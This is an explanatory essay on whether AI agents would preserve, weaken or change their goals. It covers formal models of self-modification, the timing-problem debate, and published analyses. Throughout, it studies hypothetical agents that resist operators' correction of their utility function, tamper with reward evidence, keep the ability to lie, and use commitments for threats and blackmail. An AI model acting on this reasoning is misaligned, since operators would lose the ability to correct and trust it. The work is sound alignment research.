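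Foresight can leave the agent much poorer. When p is 10%, an agent that never considers that its goal might change ends up with 32 times its original resources. An agent that does consider it spends everything at once, which is the right choice by its current goal. Foresight also gives the agent more reason to interfere with its own future preferences. If p is 5%, making its present goal permanent would raise the value of waiting from 2.5 to 32, so the agent could give up a large share of its resources to do this and still come out ahead.

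The case against investing depends heavily on assuming that the agent, judging by its present goal, sees no value in spending on later goals. Suppose instead that it values a unit spent on any later goal at least 1/32 as much as a unit spent on its present goal. Then waiting is worth at least 1 unit even if the goal is certain to change, so the agent loses nothing by investing. Someone who saves for Mozart recordings and expects to prefer Haydn in ten years has little reason to spend everything today. An agent whose preferences change slowly, each similar to the last, should therefore save far more than one whose goals are liable to reverse.

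The model also assumes that 32 times the resources are worth 32 times as much. If value grows only with the square root of resources, they are worth less than 6 times as much, and spending everything now becomes better than waiting once the risk of change exceeds about 3.4% a step, instead of 6.7%. An agent with modest needs gains less from waiting, so a smaller risk of change outweighs that gain.

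### What survives a change of goal

Philosophers dispute whether any resources are useful for every goal. Leading arguments for AI risk rely on the claim that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. David Thorstad challenges this claim in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. A draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, examines whether instrumental rationality alone makes any choice more likely than chance for Sia, an imagined AI whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. If some goals make no use of money or computing power, an agent that switches to one of them may have spent years collecting things it doesn't need.

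Real resources are probably useful to different degrees, and the growth model can allow for this. Suppose each change of goal makes a share s of the agent's resources useless. After 50 steps, its expected resources are

32(1 − ps)⁵⁰

times what it started with, scored by the goal it has at the end. If the chance of change is 5% a step, the factor is 32 when nothing is lost, 25 when each change destroys a tenth, 9 when it destroys half and 2.5 when it destroys everything. An agent can therefore afford quite frequent changes if it keeps most of its wealth in adaptable forms. Cash and general skill at planning lose little when a chess player turns to mapping. A collection of annotated openings loses nearly everything, unless the agent can sell it.

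Some projects, such as building a bridge, are worth nothing until they are complete. If a goal has an independent chance p of changing at each step, the chance that it lasts for n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, an agent has about a 90% chance of finishing a 10-step task under the goal it started with, a 37% chance for 100 steps, and less than 1% for 500. Long projects that serve only one goal therefore need stability most. A change of goal partway through may make the work worthless under every preference ranking the agent ever has, because the old goal required a finished bridge and the new one doesn't require a bridge.

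An agent needs little stability to complete a short task. If a chess program wins its game before its goal changes, it has succeeded by the goal it had during the game. An unstable agent can also carry out a long project if something else keeps the target fixed, such as operators who keep giving it the next step of the same plan. The result may then rank high by the operators' preferences even though the agent is indifferent to it.

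If an agent gathers general resources, the stability of its preferences mainly affects whether it achieves the goals it has along the way. Stability matters much less to anyone who has to deal with the agent at the end. An agent with 32 times its original resources can pursue its goal at step 50 as forcefully as if it had held that goal from the start. But people who had studied its goal at step 1 could be badly wrong about how it will use those resources.

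## Would an agent that resists correction give up its utility function?

An agent that foresees a change in its goal may expect to lose most of what it now wants, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that any sufficiently intelligent system will therefore tend to preserve its goals. He called this tendency a "drive". *Instrumental succession* explains that he meant a disposition, not a feeling, but some readers found the word too human. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument in 2012, he used the term "instrumental values" instead.

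Bostrom's version is part of his instrumental convergence thesis. He counted keeping one's present goals, which he called goal-content integrity, among the convergent instrumental goals. His reason, as *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises it, is that an agent is more likely to work towards its present goals in the future if it still has them then.

When somebody wants to change an agent's goal, the argument runs as follows:

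1. The agent predicts what it would do after the change, and what it would do without it.
2. It scores both futures by its present utility function.
3. After the change it would work towards something else, so that future gets the lower score.
4. It therefore refuses the change, and tries to prevent it if prevention costs less than the change would.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a compact form of the argument. According to the paper, the conclusion holds even if the agent has some mechanism for altering its utility function, provided that the agent cares only about maximising that function and is intelligent enough to predict which actions would alter it.

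The argument also assumes that the agent scores the future by its present utility function. But "an agent maximises its utility" could also mean that it judges each day by whatever function it will have on that day. Intelligence doesn't determine which of these an agent does. A more intelligent agent predicts more accurately what its changed self would do, but it still needs a way to score the outcomes it predicts.

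A reader wrote the two rules as formulas in a comment under *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a forum post announcing a philosophy paper on goal preservation. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_t the function the agent has at time t, and t0 the moment of decision. An agent that protects its goal maximises the expected value of

Σ V_t0(s_t),

with the same function in every term. The other kind of agent maximises the expected value of

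Σ V_t(s_t),

where the function may differ from one term to the next. If an agent of this second kind can choose its own later functions, it can raise the total by choosing ones that are easy to satisfy.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved how agents with different scoring rules behave when they can rewrite themselves. In their model, one part of each action affects the world and the other picks the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent can leave itself unchanged by picking the function it already has. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

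In a second version of the model, the agent directly picks its next policy instead of its next utility function. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. In both versions, the agent can make any modification at any time. No real agent has that much control over itself, but Everitt and colleagues wanted to show that a suitably built agent would not use this power, in which case an agent with less power would do no worse.

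Let h_k be everything that has happened up to step k, and u_k the agent's utility function at that step. At step t, the three agents maximise the expected values of these sums, taken over every k from t onwards:

- Hedonistic agent: Σ γ^(k−t) u_(k+1)(h_k). It scores each step by the function it will have just chosen at that step.
- Ignorant agent: Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k). It scores every step by its present function, and predicts its later actions as if its present policy would always choose them.
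- Realistic agent: Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k). It also scores every step by its present function, but predicts that each later action will come from the policy it will have by then.

The formulas for the ignorant and realistic agents look the same, but the agents expect different histories. An ignorant agent that considers turning itself into a cake-baker still expects to spend next week making paperclips.

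Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, the best policy is to adopt a utility function that gives every situation a score of 1. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 ÷ (1 − γ), and this one reaches that limit. If γ is 0.9, the agent gets the maximum of 10 whatever happens in the world.

The ignorant agent predicts the same future whether or not it modifies itself, so it calculates the same value either way. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore leave itself alone or wreck itself by accident, perhaps by damaging its own circuits while doing something else.

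The theorem about the realistic agent supports Omohundro. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, then every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by that function. The proof considers a successor policy that would act worse, by the first function, after some observation that might occur. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, handing control to this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the present policy, so an optimal agent doesn't do it. Its next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

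Bill Hibbard had already reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains. He reasoned that an agent has no reason to modify itself if it gains nothing. Everitt and colleagues dropped this condition, and their agent still makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties. They also point out that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents, which shows how much it depends on his tie-breaking rule.

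One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the agent's utility function to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic agent types the command, and then only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. A realistic agent foresees that after the change it would have no reason to play good moves and would win fewer games, so it keeps playing chess.

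### What the theorem leaves open

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function, and a realistic agent is by definition one that maximises that function. They therefore call its good performance "nearly tautological". The theorem is still useful because it shows that designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification. Such a penalty would be hard to write, since it would have to permit useful changes, like rewriting the agent's code to run faster.

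The theorem also allows the realistic agent to change its utility function. It covers only the actions the agent actually takes, so the agent may adopt a function that would lead it to act badly in situations it will never reach. A commenter under *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* gave an example. An agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and its best plan is to fetch materials and then make the clips. While fetching the materials, it could drop the part of its function about killing. If it couldn't make extra clips at the next step by killing someone, it will act the same way with or without that part, so it loses nothing as measured by its original function.

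The agent may also cheat without changing its utility function. If the chess agent's function rewards reported wins, the agent might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because the agent has changed only the evidence that its function uses.

The model also doesn't include anyone else who could change the agent. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless list correction among the difficulties with realistic agents. If the designers specify the first utility function wrongly and later want to replace it, the agent will resist them. A similar difficulty arises if they want the agent to learn its utility function over time. Learning changes the function, so a realistic agent would prefer to rewrite itself to stop learning.

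A hedonistic agent isn't necessarily easier to correct, because it willingly gives up its original utility function but may then resist losing the new one. Everitt and colleagues describe the worst case as a survival agent, which cares only about continuing to receive perfect scores. They also mention milder cases, in which the agent is indifferent to being shut down, and they leave open which conditions lead to each. The outcome plausibly depends partly on whether the new function also gives full marks to the time after a shutdown, in which case the agent loses nothing by being off.

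### A hundred days of paperclips

Suppose an agent makes one paperclip a day for 100 days, and its utility function gives it 1 point for each clip. The agent doesn't discount future points, and nothing else makes paperclips. On the evening of day 10, with ten clips made and 90 days left, somebody offers it a new utility function. One option gives 1 point for each cake, and the agent could bake one cake a day. Another gives 2 points a day whatever happens, and an agent with that function would stop making clips.

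| Choice on day 10 | Points the realistic agent expects | Points the hedonistic agent expects | Points the ignorant agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip function | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Take the cake function | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Take the function that gives 2 points a day | 0 | 180 | 90 |

The realistic agent compares 90 further clips with none and refuses both offers. It can predict that its later self would be content with cakes, but cakes have no value under the utility function it has on day 10. It would accept only if the change led to more clips than refusing would.

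The hedonistic agent doesn't mind whether it makes clips or cakes, since it expects to collect 90 points either way. It takes the 2-point function eagerly, as it would any function that was easy enough to satisfy. (Everitt and colleagues allow at most 1 point per step. Under that limit, an effortless point a day would tempt the agent only if it sometimes failed to make its clip.)

The ignorant agent expects 90 clips whatever it chooses, so it has no reason to prefer either option. If it adopts the cake function, it will bake cakes from day 11 and make no more clips, although it had predicted 90.

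The same numbers show how strongly the realistic agent would resist an unwanted change. Suppose its operators are about to install the cake function themselves. The agent can try to block them, but the attempt takes 20 days of production and works half the time. If it works, the agent has 70 days left to make clips, so resisting yields 35 clips on average, while giving in yields none. By day 80, the same attempt would use up all the remaining days, so the agent would gain nothing.

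An agent that wants only today's clip also scores the future by its present utility function. But by the evening of day 10, nothing that happens later can lower that score, as with the factory agent that cared only about the current day's output.

### The timing problem

A realistic agent keeps its goal because of how it evaluates possible futures. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to show that almost any rational agent would keep its goal, even a superintelligence unlike anything people have met. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality alone supports this claim. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*), they argue that an agent is never instrumentally irrational merely because it abandons its goal.

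They distinguish two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to achieve an end, which is also how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality. Ends-rationality is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. For example, someone who wants to cross a river but walks away from the only bridge shows little means-rationality. Even a person who plans well may show little ends-rationality if their goal is to count every blade of grass in the county.

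Southan and colleagues restrict the argument for goal preservation to means-rationality. People usually pair that argument with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. An agent that chose its ends for good reasons wouldn't fit that thesis, and it might also reason its way out of its original goal. The argument also can't assume that an agent would see its later conduct as morally wrong, or that a change of goal would make its life go worse, because a superintelligence might have neither moral beliefs nor well-being.

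With those reasons set aside, the timing problem is that there is no time at which an agent has a goal and fails at it because it gave the goal up. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. While the agent still has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it. Once it abandons the goal, means-rationality no longer requires any steps towards it.

In one example, a woman called Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. In the discussion under *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic counted the times Ronya is offered cake and doesn't eat it. The critic found none if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it, and concluded that on Monday she ought to keep it. Southan counted none in either case, because by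 Tuesday eating cake is no longer her goal. He added that cake wasn't the best example for his argument.

The critic thought that Southan must be either ignoring the future or scoring it by the goal Ronya will have later. In the second case, she would do best to choose a goal that is always satisfied, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan rejected both descriptions. He claimed only that Ronya leaves no goal of hers unsatisfied by abandoning the one she has, not that she gains anything by it. The critic was looking for a rule for what an agent should choose, whereas Southan was describing which choices are irrational. If neither choice is irrational, something other than means-rationality has to explain why an agent makes one of them.

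### Marian and the button

The strongest replies concern the moment when the agent decides. In one critic's simplified version of an example from the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she can press a "goal preserve" button. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will never be finished, but she doesn't press it.

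According to the timing argument, Marian does nothing irrational on either day. She paints on day 1, when she wants the wall blue, and stops on day 2, when she no longer does. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall blue and knows it won't get painted unless she keeps that goal.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it arranges now to lack something it will need later. For example, Marian would be irrational to give away her only brush on the first evening, because she would wake up on day 2 wanting a blue wall and unable to paint it. But they make an exception when the thing she will lack is the goal itself. She would then wake up wanting something else, so she would never fail to achieve a goal that she still has.

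The critic answered that someone is means-irrational if they don't take the necessary means to a goal they have, whether or not they achieve it. People can fail through bad luck without being irrational, and an irrational person can succeed by accident. On this view, Marian is means-irrational on day 1 because she doesn't press the button.

This reply seems right about Marian as the example describes her. On day 1 she wants a blue wall, and the wall stays unfinished whether she gives away the brush or lets the goal lapse. The paper's exception depends on whether anyone will be left with a frustrated goal, but Marian's goal was about the wall. If she only wanted to avoid frustration, she could have done so by never wanting to paint.

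Philosophers also disagree about the form of the rule that Marian may have broken. On a narrow-scope view, anyone who has an end must take the necessary means to it. On a wide-scope view, they must either take the means or give up the end. The wide-scope view lets people escape the demand by dropping the goal, but this helps the timing argument only if they drop it then and there. Marian keeps her goal all through day 1 and still doesn't press the button, so she does neither of the things the wide-scope rule allows that day.

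The timing argument also relies on the assumption that an agent isn't irrational if there is no particular moment at which it is irrational. Some philosophers had questioned that assumption before the paper appeared. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. For instance, a person who means to write a book can have a decent reason to do something else on each day for ten years and still be irrational over the decade. So showing that an agent is irrational at no particular moment may not be enough to show that it is rational overall. This doesn't refute Southan and colleagues, who could answer that Marian had her goal for only one day and worked on it that day.

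### What it takes to have a goal

In the same discussion, Seth Herd argued that the dispute is about what a goal is. A goal normally works like a desire: it makes the agent choose whatever it expects will achieve the goal. If Marian's goal works like this, it will make her press the button. Herd compared having a goal without this property to telling your boss that your goal is to finish a report you have no desire to finish. Southan agreed that this was the place to look for a weakness in his argument, and said he was working on another paper about it.

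Southan himself defines a goal more broadly, as an end the agent intends to bring about. He doubts that having a terminal goal is in itself a reason to keep it. He imagines an altruist, an egoist and an AI that wants to destroy buildings, and says that if someone told him the altruist and the egoist should protect their goals, he would want to know why.

Another commenter argued that someone who cared about not killing as Gandhi did would also refuse to become a person willing to kill. A complete egoist may likewise refuse to become an altruist. The commenter later distinguished the object of a preference, such as the destruction of buildings, from the rule an agent uses to score the future. Two agents may both want buildings destroyed, but one maximises Σ V_t0(s_t), which scores every future state by its initial values, and so guards this aim. The other maximises Σ V_t(s_t), which scores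 each state by the values it holds at that time, and would swap the aim for an easier one. "Goal" may be a natural name for the object alone, and the commenter suggested that "terminal preferences" might cover both the object and the rule.

Separating the two removes much of the disagreement. If a goal is only an object, then knowing an agent's goal doesn't tell us whether the agent will keep it, and Southan and colleagues are right that knowing the agent is means-rational doesn't tell us either. If having a goal includes scoring the whole future by it, the agent will keep the goal, for the reason given in Everitt and colleagues' proof. The timing problem doesn't undermine their theorem, which applies to agents that score the future this way and doesn't imply that every rational agent must.

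It is harder to say how an agent would behave if it had a goal but no interest in keeping it. The commenter found all the formal versions strange. An agent that maximises Σ V_t(s_t), for example, would replace its goal at once with something trivial if it could, so it isn't indifferent to changes in its goal. The commenter thought nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to describe an agent that doesn't mind whether people change its goals or shut it down. Southan thought goals of this shallower kind were possible in principle, but said he hadn't considered how to build a system with them.

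### From "not irrational" to "likely"

Even if the timing argument succeeds completely, it doesn't predict that any AI will abandon its goals. Southan said this several times in the discussion. He granted that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, since it usually makes success more likely, but claimed that an agent which abandoned its goal would break no rule of instrumental rationality. To judge whether operators will be able to change an AI's goal, we need to know what the AI will probably do, and the argument only covers what it could do without being irrational.

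*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows how to state such a prediction precisely. It defines convergence in terms of a random agent, meaning an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function comes from some random process. A ranking of one option above another is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher option as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher option, and absolutely convergent if it is almost certain to. The paper applies these definitions to power, but we could also apply them to the choice between keeping a goal and abandoning it.

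The answer depends on which kinds of agent are in the population. Suppose we offer a utility function that is very easy to satisfy to a thousand agents like the paperclip maker, each with a different long-term goal. If all of them are realistic, nearly all will refuse. If 400 are realistic and 600 are ignorant and toss a coin, about 700 will refuse. If the other 600 are hedonistic instead, only 400 will refuse. All of these outcomes are possible even if no agent makes a mistake in choosing means to its ends. To predict what AI systems will do, we therefore need to know how often training produces each kind of agent.

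The commenter who wrote the two formulas thought that people would probably build agents that protect their goals, because humans are roughly like that, current AI systems seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that aren't. Training might also favour systems that already have a goal and merely act as their trainers want, if this is easier to learn than the trainers' real wishes. Southan found the argument plausible but pointed out that it relies on future AI resembling humans or present systems, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to apply to any superintelligence, however alien.

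*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that when an agent has several goals, self-preservation may serve one of them without serving the whole set, so we can't predict that the agent will preserve itself without knowing its other goals and how much each one counts. The same holds for goal preservation. If the paperclip agent also cares about obeying its operators, and values one act of obedience at 200 clips, it will let them install the cake function on day 10 and give up its 90 clips. It still scores the future by its present function when it makes this choice.

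Whether a trained system resists correction may depend largely on how far ahead its objective reaches. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for ways to meet an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. *Institutional AI* suggests that such a model might try to avoid modification if its objective extends across parameter updates, the changes that training makes to the model's internal numbers. For example, retraining a model after a conversation would not interfere with an objective of finishing that conversation well, but it could interfere with an objective for next year.

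## Would it let its utility function weaken, or invert it?

The two offers that the paperclip agent refused on day 10 would each have given it a different goal. A change can also keep the goal and alter only how much it counts. The agent might want paperclips less, or it might want as few as possible. To compare these cases, suppose something multiplies the agent's utility function U by a constant c, and the agent then chooses between a plan that yields 90 clips and one that yields 40.

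| Value of c | Score of the 90-clip plan | Score of the 40-clip plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 | 90 clips |
| 0.5 | 45 | 20 | 90 clips |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| −1 | −90 | −40 | 40 clips |

If U is the agent's only objective, multiplying it by any positive c leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, because every expected utility is scaled by the same factor. With c at 0.5, each clip is worth half a point, but the agent makes the same choices, including whether to resist. In the earlier example, trying to block the operators yielded 35 clips on average, and giving in yielded none. With c at 0.001, the agent compares 0.035 points with 0 and still resists. Operators who lowered c to make such an agent more docile would achieve nothing, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

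An agent with a single goal makes the same choices for any positive c. At c = 0 it is indifferent between all outcomes, and any negative c reverses every preference it has. The agent therefore can't lose interest in its goal gradually as c falls to zero.

Weakening makes a difference only if the agent also cares about something that c doesn't multiply. Suppose it also wants to save electricity, and the power needed for one clip is worth 0.3 points to it. It still makes clips with c at 0.5, but stops if c falls below 0.3.

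Wanting something less is also different from getting less of it. If a flood ruins half the wire, the agent's best plan may yield 45 clips instead of 90. It will carry out that plan, but it will value each clip as much as before. Once somebody delivers more wire, it will make more clips.

### A falling weight

Imagine an agent that will divide 100 hours between mapping the sea floor and playing chess. It values x hours of mapping at √x and the remaining hours of chess at √(100 − x), so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. Its total,

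√x + √(100 − x),

is highest when it spends 50 hours on each. Now suppose the weight on mapping falls from 1 to c before the agent has spent any of the hours. It will then maximise

c√x + √(100 − x),

which means mapping for 100c² ÷ (1 + c²) hours. The present agent can predict this and score the result by its present weights. The score is

10(1 + c) ÷ √(1 + c²),

compared with about 14.14 if the weights stay equal.

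| Weight on mapping (c) | Hours of mapping | Loss by the present weights | Time worth giving up to prevent the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 0.001% | 9 seconds |
| 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.14% | 17 minutes |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5% | 10 hours |
| 0 | 0 | 29% | 50 hours |

The agent loses very little from a small change because it starts from the best division of its time. Near that point, moving an hour from mapping to chess gains almost as much value from chess as it loses from mapping. The loss grows roughly with the square of the change, so a fall of 0.1 loses about a hundred times as much as a fall of 0.01.

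Protecting a utility function takes effort, such as checking for changes or keeping backup copies. If protection takes this agent an hour, it is worthwhile only when the weight would otherwise fall below about 0.82. An agent that scores the whole future by its present function can therefore let that function weaken a little, because preventing it would take more effort than it is worth. Somebody who cared only about the map would have more reason to prevent this, because with c at 0.9 the value of the mapping falls by 5%, while the agent loses only 0.14% by its own weights.

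The square roots matter here, because without them even a small drift in the weights can cause a significant loss. Suppose instead that every hour of mapping is worth 1 point and every hour of chess 0.95 points. The agent then maps for all 100 hours. It still does so if the weight on mapping falls to 0.96, but if the weight falls to 0.94, it switches entirely to chess and loses 5% by its present weights.

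Small changes to the weights can also add up. Suppose that, for the agent with the square roots, the weight on mapping falls by a tenth of its current value each month for seven months, to about 0.48, and the agent then spends its 100 hours. Judged by the original weights, the result is 5.7% worse, and it would have been worth giving up 11 hours to prevent this. But each month the agent judges the next fall by its current weights, which never put the loss above 0.14%. If blocking one month's fall takes half an hour, an agent that looks only one month ahead will never do it, because the loss it would prevent is too small to justify the time.

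### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) describes the same problem using a thought experiment from the forum LessWrong. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, even for $1 million, because he is a pacifist and knows people would die if he took it. This is the usual argument for goal preservation, applied to a person instead of an AI.

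Alexander then changes the offer to a pill that makes Gandhi only 1% less reluctant to murder, still for $1 million. Gandhi accepts because a man with 99% of his reluctance is very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money might save lives if he gave it to charity. Alexander then has him receive the same offer again.

The original Gandhi might take five pills for $5 million if he is sure that he would keep to his ideals with 95% of his pacifism. But the 95% Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he already is, but no more. The 95% Gandhi then takes five more pills, the 90% Gandhi does the same, and eventually Gandhi is killing people in the streets of Delhi. He has become the murderer he refused to become in one step, although no Gandhi along the way agreed to a change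 he found alarming.

If Gandhi foresees this and can't bind his later selves, he should refuse even the first pill. But he would then miss out on $5 million for a change he considers harmless. He would do better to set a limit in advance. Alexander suggests that he could swear to take only five pills, or give a friend the things he values most, with instructions to destroy them all if he takes a sixth. Such a limit is called a "Schelling fence", after Schelling points, which here are arbitrary points that become special because people treat them as dividing lines.

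The fence has to hold even after five pills, when Gandhi will wish he had set the limit at 90%. An oath restrains him only if he still cares about keeping oaths. The arrangement with the friend is probably more reliable, because Gandhi is likely to care about his own possessions however he feels about murder.

Values can also change without a pill. Alexander describes playing the computer game *Civilization* on a work night and planning to stop at midnight. At midnight he badly wants ten more minutes, and going to bed at 12:10 seems hardly any worse. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. His remedy is to treat midnight as the only believable place to stop, so that he must choose between stopping then and playing all night.

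The mapping agent could limit how far its preferences drift by storing a copy of its original weights. Every month, a separate program would compare the current weights with that copy, rather than with last month's weights, and restore the originals if the weight on mapping had fallen below 0.82. At that point the agent would slightly prefer its current weights, so the program would have to be able to restore the originals without the agent's consent.

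### Inversion

Judged by a utility function U, inverting U is much worse than weakening it. An agent that maximises −U picks whichever available action it expects to produce the least U, so no other utility function could lead an agent with the same abilities and beliefs to do worse by U. An agent with an unrelated goal, such as baking cakes, damages U only through neglect or as a side effect of pursuing its own goal.

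How much worse inversion is depends on how much harm the agent can do. Suppose the weight on mapping becomes −1. If the agent can only divide its time between mapping and chess, it spends no time on mapping, just as it would with a weight of 0, and it loses the same 29%. But suppose it can also spend time corrupting charts that already exist, and that y hours of this destroy √y of mapping value. The inverted agent then spends 50 hours corrupting charts and 50 playing chess. By the original weights, its score is

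−√50 + √50 = 0,

which is a loss of 100%. Even a 1% chance of this costs the agent 1% on average, about seven times as much as a certain fall to 0.9. An agent that tolerates a little drift may therefore still guard carefully against inversion.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on his 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then works against its original goal instead of just failing to achieve it.

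An agent that scores the future by U won't normally choose to invert U, so the main risks of inversion are mistakes and outside interference. A tiny mistake may be enough, like the flipped signs in Flint's example of the robot and the ball. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a real case. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in ways that human labellers preferred, for example with positive sentiment. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a term that keeps a model's writing close to natural language. The model therefore kept producing natural language while optimising for negative sentiment. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings,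 so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after the training had finished.

GPT-2 wasn't protecting an earlier goal and had no say in its training, so the episode isn't evidence about what an agent would choose. It does show that an ordinary programming mistake can reverse what a system optimises for without ruining its abilities. A flipped reward leads to whatever ranks lowest. Here that was explicit text, because the researchers had tried to keep it out, and most people wouldn't think of that as the opposite of cheerful prose. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum post prompted by this episode, discusses the same mistake in an AGI. Its writer had previously thought the worst scenarios would require some kind of negative miracle.

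### When a change serves the present goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both accepted that agents will sometimes want to change their own utility functions. Omohundro's talk lists three such cases, and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists four, with some overlap. In all of them, the agent changes its function because it expects to score higher on its current one.

An agent may delete part of its utility function to save storage. Bostrom says that this makes sense if that part takes a lot of storage or processing compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. Suppose a clause about penguins takes up memory worth 0.01 points. The agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever needing the clause, which would then be worth 5 points. Keeping it is worth 0.005 points on average, less than the memory is worth, so the agent deletes it. In effect, it sets c to 0 for one part of its function.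 Under Everitt and colleagues' theorem, an agent can drop parts that could never affect its behaviour. If storage is scarce, it also has a reason to drop parts that probably won't. Omohundro thought this case unlikely to matter much.

An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. Omohundro imagines an agent with a utility function he calls obscure, the total time for which its stored utility function is zero. It does best by replacing the stored function with one that is always zero. He doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. In Bostrom's more familiar example, an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion would add compassion to its final goals.

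Bostrom thinks people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. But sometimes they knowingly choose to change them. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. Bostrom suggests they may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and the change in values comes with those. On either explanation, the person accepts the new value because of something they already value.

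The other cases depend on how other agents respond. Those agents may prefer it to have certain goals, and Bostrom points out that it could then change its goals to please or frustrate them. They may also use its goals to predict what it will do. Omohundro, who credits Carl Shulman with the idea, says that an agent might add a desire for retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off. If it can show potential attackers that it has this desire, they may leave it alone.

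### Promises, threats and bargains

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this last idea at length in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They ask why an agent that could produce more paperclips by acting differently wouldn't just act that way and keep its old function. Their answer is that other agents may respond to the function itself. Suppose a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything you value unless your utility function changes. Acting as if it had changed won't help, because the villain can see that it hasn't.

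In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent's choice of utility function has no direct effect on the world, so nobody can respond to it. Miller and colleagues consider agents that care how others treat them and whose utility functions those others can at least partly see. Such an agent should change its utility function if it expects the change to leave it better off, as judged by its current one.

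They give the example of an AGI that promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose her being nice gains the AGI 10 paperclips and rewarding her uses up 3. Once Alice has been nice, the AGI has no reason to reward her, and if she expects this, she won't be nice and the AGI gets nothing. But if the AGI visibly changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking its word, it will prefer to give up the 3 paperclips, and Alice can rely on it. It then gains 7 paperclips by its original utility function. The same kind of penalty makes a threat believable when carrying it out would otherwise not be worthwhile.

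The AGI might still keep its ability to lie about some things. Miller and colleagues describe a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they are unsure which it is, they only raid the fields. An AGI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so silence reveals a weak one, and the attackers destroy the castle half the time. If everyone knows the AGI can lie, its announcements reveal nothing, and the attackers always raid the fields. If destruction of the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 20, an AGI that can't lie loses 50 on average, while one that can lie loses only 20.

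An AGI might add a strong dislike of bad deals to its utility function to help it bargain. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100, and get nothing if they can't. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents have made this change, they get nothing. Miller and colleagues therefore think it is very uncertain what changes an AGI would make for bargaining.

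To deter blackmail, the AGI could give itself a large penalty for paying, so that blackmailers expect to gain nothing by threatening it. It would have to define blackmail carefully. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until somebody pays is also making a demand, and an AGI that refused every demand would miss out on useful trades. The AGI could also become a better blackmailer by making itself reliably carry out its threats when victims refuse and leave them alone when they pay.

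An agent might even invert part of its utility function on purpose. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could visibly change its function to give green paperclips a large negative value. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and those paperclips would have positive value under its original function.

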